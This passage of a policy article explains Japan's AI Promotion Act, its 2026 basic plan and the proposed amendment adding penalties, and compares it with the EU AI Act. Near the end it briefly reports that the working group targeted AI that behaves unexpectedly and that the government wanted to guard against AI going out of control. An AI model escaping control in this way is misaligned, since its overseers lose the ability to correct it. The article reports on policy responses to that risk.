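The second plan also promises "AI sovereignty". The government uses the term to mean avoiding too much dependence on any one country or company while still cooperating with foreign partners. It plans to make GENAI open source so that local governments can use it, to develop AI models for robots in Japan and to build a successor to the Fugaku supercomputer.

On safety, the government's main commitments were to:

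- carry out investigations under Article 16 more flexibly, and keep reviewing the act;
- collect information about AI incidents at the headquarters and use it to prompt ministries to check their own rules;
- recruit more technical staff for the AI Safety Institute and have it evaluate the most capable models for threats to national security;
- expand advice services for people who suffer harm from AI;
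- hold an international AI summit in Japan.

The plan names the ministries responsible for each measure but gives few deadlines or sums of money. Its largest figures are in a footnote citing projections from other government councils, which add up to roughly ¥100 trillion of public and private investment in vertical AI, physical AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. The plan does not commit the government to spending this money.

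Alignment research, the first request in both Diet resolutions, does not appear by name in the English translation of the plan. The closest measures are the institute's model evaluations and work on "technical controls such as guardrails". The government intends to reconsider the 2019 principles for a society that relies on AI, although the plan is still based on them.

The government acknowledged that by 2025 Japan had fallen further behind other growing countries in AI use and private investment. The act was new that year and is unlikely to have caused this, but there was no early sign that it was achieving its main purpose.

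The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in June 2026 that it had less than a week to comment on the draft plan. It asked for about a month and said the consultation on the December guideline had been similarly short. Frequent revision helps the government keep up with the technology, but short consultations give outsiders little time to find mistakes.

### The proposed amendment

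In October 2026 the government put a review of the act on the agenda of a new council on AI and digital reform, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. A Cabinet Office working group began discussing the legal changes on 28 October and had a draft outline by 18 November. The government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill on 27 November. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) attributed the change to a rise in cyberattacks that use AI and to the state's weak powers under the act. The LDP's Akihisa Shiozaki, by then a state minister at the Cabinet Office, spoke at a working group meeting on 27 November.

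The working group's outline would regulate only providers of AI capable of playing a central part in serious harm, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, rather than AI in general. These providers would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents. The government could demand reports, recommend safety measures and, if necessary, order them. Foreign services would come under the same rules once enough people in Japan used them. The group had not yet decided how capable a model must be for the rules to apply.

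Under the bill, a provider could face penalties for refusing to report to the government or disobeying an order, but not for poor safety measures alone. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reported that the bill would allow on-site inspections, fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000) for businesses, and up to a year in prison for individuals.

The amendment would close the gap at the fifth step of the Grok example, where a company can ignore advice without penalty under the act, but probably not for sexual deepfakes like Grok's. The working group wanted to limit the new duties to risks that could seriously disrupt society and leave other problems to existing laws and guidelines.

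## How the act differs from the EU AI Act, and the dispute over penalties

Under the EU AI Act, companies must take precautions before a risky AI system goes into use. Japan's act leaves harm from AI mostly to other laws. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* explains that a company in the EU can break the law by skipping a required procedure, while in Japan enforcement depends on whether harm has occurred. The LDP long presented Japan's approach as an advantage over Europe, but in 2026 it began asking the government to study penalties.

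### The two laws compared

The table describes the AI Promotion Act before any amendment. The EU column follows the text of the 2024 regulation.

| | AI Promotion Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To promote AI, improve citizens' lives and develop the economy | To protect health, safety and fundamental rights, and to support innovation and a single European market for AI |
| Who is bound | Mainly the government; businesses must cooperate with its measures but face no consequence for refusing | Companies and public bodies that develop, sell, import or professionally use AI |
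| Prohibited uses | None | Several, including social scoring, harmful manipulation, and inferring people's emotions at work or school |
| High-risk systems | No such category; voluntary guidelines recommend precautions that match the risk | Risk management, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and quality management |
| General-purpose models | No specific duties | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for models with "systemic risk", also testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
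| Enforcing bodies | None with power to compel; the AI Strategic Headquarters coordinates ministries | National authorities for most rules; the European Commission, through its AI Office, for general-purpose models |
| Fines | None | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for prohibited uses; up to €15 million or 3% for most other breaches |
| Foreign companies | The government can ask them to cooperate | The rules apply if they sell AI in the EU or if people there use its output |

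The maximum fine for large companies is the higher of the two amounts. The LDP AI team's advisers cited the 7% figure in their February 2024 concept paper as evidence that other governments were moving towards hard law.

Most AI systems are not subject to the EU's stricter rules. Susumu Hirano, the law professor who sat on the AI System Study Group, describes the EU AI Act's four levels of risk in Science Portal's *Recognizing the risks of entrusting our lives to AI* (2026). The EU bans systems in the top level and sets strict requirements for those in the second. In the third, companies must disclose their use of AI, for instance by telling people they are talking to a chatbot. Systems in the lowest level generally face no specific requirements.

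The EU AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. Japan's act has no equivalent threshold.

According to CSIS, the EU's requirements on risk management, documentation and transparency largely match Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, but ignoring the Japanese guidelines is not in itself illegal. CSIS attributes part of the difference to culture, suggesting that Japanese people are more comfortable with AI judging humans. This explanation is hard to test, and it does not explain why the Japanese government has since moved towards binding rules.

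### When the EU's rules apply

The EU AI Act became law on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. The bans have applied since February 2025. The duties for new general-purpose models began in August 2025, while developers of models already on sale have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission could start fining developers of general-purpose models in August 2026.

Under the original timetable, the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment were also due to start in August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The high-risk duties applied to recruitment in late 2026 unless the postponement became law before the original deadline.

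### A tool that screens job applicants

Hirano grew concerned about AI in hiring when students from his first seminar told him they had failed AI interviews and did not know why. He gives the example of an employer that tells an AI system to reject anyone with a career break of more than six months. The system might turn away a capable woman who had taken leave to have a child.

Suppose a software company sells this tool to employers in the EU. AI that filters job applications is on the regulation's high-risk list, so once the high-risk duties apply:

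1. The developer must assess the tool's risks, examine its training data for bias, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it.
2. The developer checks its own compliance, usually without an outside inspector, and registers the tool in an EU database.
3. The employer must put a competent person in charge of the tool, keep its records for at least six months and tell applicants that it is using AI.
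4. A rejected applicant can ask the employer to explain what part the tool played in the decision.

If the tool were also used to read emotions from video interviews, the ban on inferring emotions at work would normally apply. The Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment.

Under the EU AI Act, the woman in Hirano's example would know that the employer had used AI and could ask for an explanation. The act would not guarantee her an interview, and she might still need to use discrimination law to challenge the six-month rule.

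In Japan, the developer could sell the same tool without a risk assessment or registration. The government's guidelines recommend similar precautions, but the AI Promotion Act does not require the employer to tell applicants about the tool or explain a rejection. CSIS notes that Japan leaves AI in personnel decisions to existing labour law.

Japan's Equal Employment Opportunity Act may not help her much. It forbids employers to reject women because of their sex, but a rule about career breaks applies to men as well. Its ban on indirect discrimination covers only a few practices listed in ministry rules, such as requirements on height or willingness to relocate, and the list does not include career breaks. If the tool harmed many applicants, the government could investigate under Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act and advise the companies involved, but someone would first have to notice the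 pattern.

### Whether existing laws are enough

Hirano calls the AI Promotion Act "semi-hard law", meaning something between binding rules with sanctions and voluntary guidance. The term suits the government's side of the act well, because ministers have to produce a plan and guidelines. It suits the companies' side less well, because the government, according to Hirano, told the Diet that companies only had a duty to make their best efforts to cooperate.

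He argues that Japan should first enforce its current laws, then add new ones where those fail to deal with a problem. He expects the AI Strategic Headquarters to help by coordinating the ministries that enforce the existing laws.

Hiroki Habuka, a law professor and former industry ministry official, makes a related argument in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025). He says AI systems work by statistics and probability, so they often amplify old risks and do not necessarily create new ones. A regulator who already understands medicine or finance can therefore deal with AI in that field. Habuka also heads an association of nearly 100 companies that works on AI governance, so he knows industry's concerns well but is not a neutral observer.

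The argument is strongest for uses that already have a regulator, such as medical devices, and weaker for a general-purpose model not yet built into a product. At the first meeting of the government's working group on the AI law in October 2026, one member pointed out that industry laws mostly cover the use of AI and leave its development and testing without rules, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported.

Another weakness, in the case of the job-screening tool, is that existing law can punish an employer only if somebody discovers what happened, and applicants are unlikely to. Hirano notes that a company in the United States withdrew its AI interview-scoring service after a civil rights group complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator. General consumer law can therefore work against AI, but the commission can take companies to court, a power the AI Promotion Act does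 not give the Japanese government.

### Whether to wait for evidence of harm

Japanese lawmakers usually expect evidence of a problem before they pass strict rules. Hirano says that many AI risks were still speculative when the study group met, which made it difficult to define what conduct to penalize. He compares the AI Promotion Act to the Equal Employment Opportunity Act, which also began without strict rules and became tougher as society changed.

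The comparison also shows the drawback of waiting to impose binding rules, especially on a technology changing as fast as AI. The Diet passed the equal opportunity law in 1985, but employers only had to make an effort to treat women equally in recruitment until a binding ban took effect in 1999.

By 2026 the LDP itself had turned against waiting, writing in its *AI White Paper 2.0* that Japan must fundamentally reconsider the practice of starting to legislate only after a serious accident. This is a good argument for letting the government collect information early, but a weaker one for detailed safety rules, since officials who do not yet understand a risk may require the wrong precautions.

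Habuka says the complexity of AI risks was one reason Japan did not regulate advanced models in 2025. He also cites the policy change in Washington and the October 2024 election, which left a divided Diet where major reforms were harder to pass. The election is a doubtful explanation for the lack of penalties, because the opposition was not clearly against them. According to Hirano, critics in the Diet said a best-efforts duty was too weak, and both committees asked the government to consider stronger measures.

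### Whether penalties would slow adoption

Supporters of the act also fear that sanctions would make companies more cautious about a technology that Japan already uses less than other rich countries. At the October 2026 meeting, a working group member warned that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a new law covered them.

But public distrust can slow adoption too. In the official summary of their February 2025 interim report, the AI Strategy Council and the study group mentioned widespread anxiety about AI and Japan's slow progress in using it, and concluded that the country needed to ensure transparency. In the KPMG survey that the government cited for its bill, most Japanese respondents wanted AI regulated, and few thought existing rules were enough.

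Those answers show that the government had not persuaded people that existing rules were enough, but not that the public wants fines. Respondents may also not have known which laws already applied to AI. Neither side has good evidence of how penalties would affect adoption in Japan, which has not yet tried them.

The objection has less force against rules for a handful of developers. A shop that uses a chatbot need not worry about a duty that applies only to the model's developer. Some of these developers also want regulation. On 11 November 2026 the working group heard from six AI companies. Anthropic's Japanese arm told it that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for developers of the most advanced models, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. Google asked the government to avoid duties that apply before a product's release.

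Anthropic's support is some evidence that a narrow law would not drive developers away. But Anthropic already has to comply with rules in the EU and California, so a Japanese law that accepted the same tests and reports, as Anthropic requested, would add little to its costs. A Japanese start-up without a compliance department might be less willing to support such a law.

### Companies that will not cooperate

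The most direct objection to the act is that a company can ignore the government, as the Grok case and the later refusals to cooperate under Article 16 showed.

Defenders of voluntary cooperation can point to the LDP's relations with American developers. In Jiji Press' *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026), Masaaki Taira, by then head of the party's cybersecurity headquarters, said the LDP had built trust with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google over several years. He was discussing Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic restricted access to because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. A senior Anthropic official had promised him whatever help the company could give.

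Japan could not have obtained that help just by threatening a fine. But Taira also said that companies could not judge some of the risks, such as those to diplomacy and security, and he wanted the prime minister's office to work directly with the White House. Good relations with three companies would also help little if a fourth refused to talk.

Penalties do not entirely solve the problem of foreign companies either. If Japan can collect fines only from businesses with staff or assets in the country, domestic companies may bear most of the burden. SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, raised this concern with the working group and asked for rules that worked equally well wherever a provider was based. The EU partly addresses the problem by requiring many foreign providers to appoint a representative in Europe, which gives regulators someone to contact but does not guarantee that the company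 will pay.

### The LDP's change of position in 2026

In April 2026 the LDP's AI and web3 Subcommittee prepared a proposal for the government to study penalties for businesses that ignore its requests for information. Asia Today's *Japan ruling party seeks AI penalties over deepfakes, piracy* (2026) linked the proposal to concern about deepfakes and copyright. Foreign AI services had produced images and videos resembling Japanese anime and manga characters without permission. The party wanted such companies to explain their safeguards, how they handled training data and what they had done to fix the problem.

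The subcommittee's *AI White Paper 2.0*, dated 19 May 2026, asked the Cabinet Office to examine "more effective and appropriate measures, including penalties" against bad-faith operators that did not comply with requests under Article 16. Its main reason was that Japan must not get less information in an emergency than the United States, Europe and China, whose governments have broader legal powers. The concept paper of February 2024 had given much the same warning.

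The party described its new approach as a move from "more or less regulation" to "designing trust". It wanted to combine rules, technical controls such as model evaluations and audits, and better public understanding of AI. Penalties for withholding information would still mean more regulation than Japan had, although the slogan suggests that the party had moved beyond the argument over how much to regulate.

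It was still very different from the EU's approach. The party did not propose bans or a list of high-risk uses. It asked the government only to keep examining whether it was necessary to require safety reporting by operators of AI that is especially important to society.

Taira continued to present Japan as an alternative to Europe. In the Jiji interview, published the same day as the white paper, he said that the LDP had "distinguished ourselves from the European Union and its extensive regulations" through its AI-friendly policy. He was more explicit than Hirai, who did not discuss the EU's AI rules in his signed texts of 2019 and 2024. Taira's remark is consistent with the white paper, since a country can punish companies for hiding information and still regulate much less than the EU does.

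### The government's response

The government did not adopt the proposal at once. Its June draft revision of the AI Basic Plan emphasised cooperation with foreign agencies and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*. In the final plan in July, the government promised more flexible investigations and continued review of the act.

By the autumn the government was preparing binding rules. Prime Minister Takaichi told an international conference on AI security on 9 November that Japan was reviewing the AI law and related systems. The working group had seven members, including Naoto Ikegai, Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, three of the five people who wrote the 2024 concept paper. The government had left the duties proposed in that paper out of its bill two years earlier, and the three were now helping to design new ones.

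At its first meeting, members said that voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked in only some cases. One suggested that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. Another noted that Article 16 covers cases where AI has already infringed people's rights, and asked whether the government should be able to demand reports when harm was only likely.

The group's November outline went further than the LDP had asked in May by proposing safety duties and government orders as well as penalties for withholding information. The group concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons and AI that behaves unexpectedly, whereas the LDP's April proposal was mainly about deepfakes and copyright. The Chinese technology site IT Home, citing the Japanese news agency Kyodo, reported that the government wanted to guard against AI going out of control.

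In keeping with some of the reasoning behind the 2025 act, the group saw no need to change the basic policy of promoting AI and rejected a general law covering every AI risk. Its penalties would apply only to defiance of the government, whereas in the EU a developer can be fined for breaching the safety duty itself.

The fines would also be much smaller. For a developer of general-purpose models with worldwide turnover of $10 billion, the EU's 3% limit would be $300 million, nearly 500 times the proposed Japanese maximum of ¥100 million. A large company might decide that the Japanese fine was worth paying, though the proposed prison terms for individuals and the government's power to name companies publicly could make it reconsider.

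The government plans to submit the bill to the Diet in 2027, according to Faisal. The working group would leave most everyday uses of AI to existing laws and guidelines, and was considering an exemption for specialised services that pose little risk of serious harm. An employer in Japan could therefore still use the job-screening tool without telling applicants.
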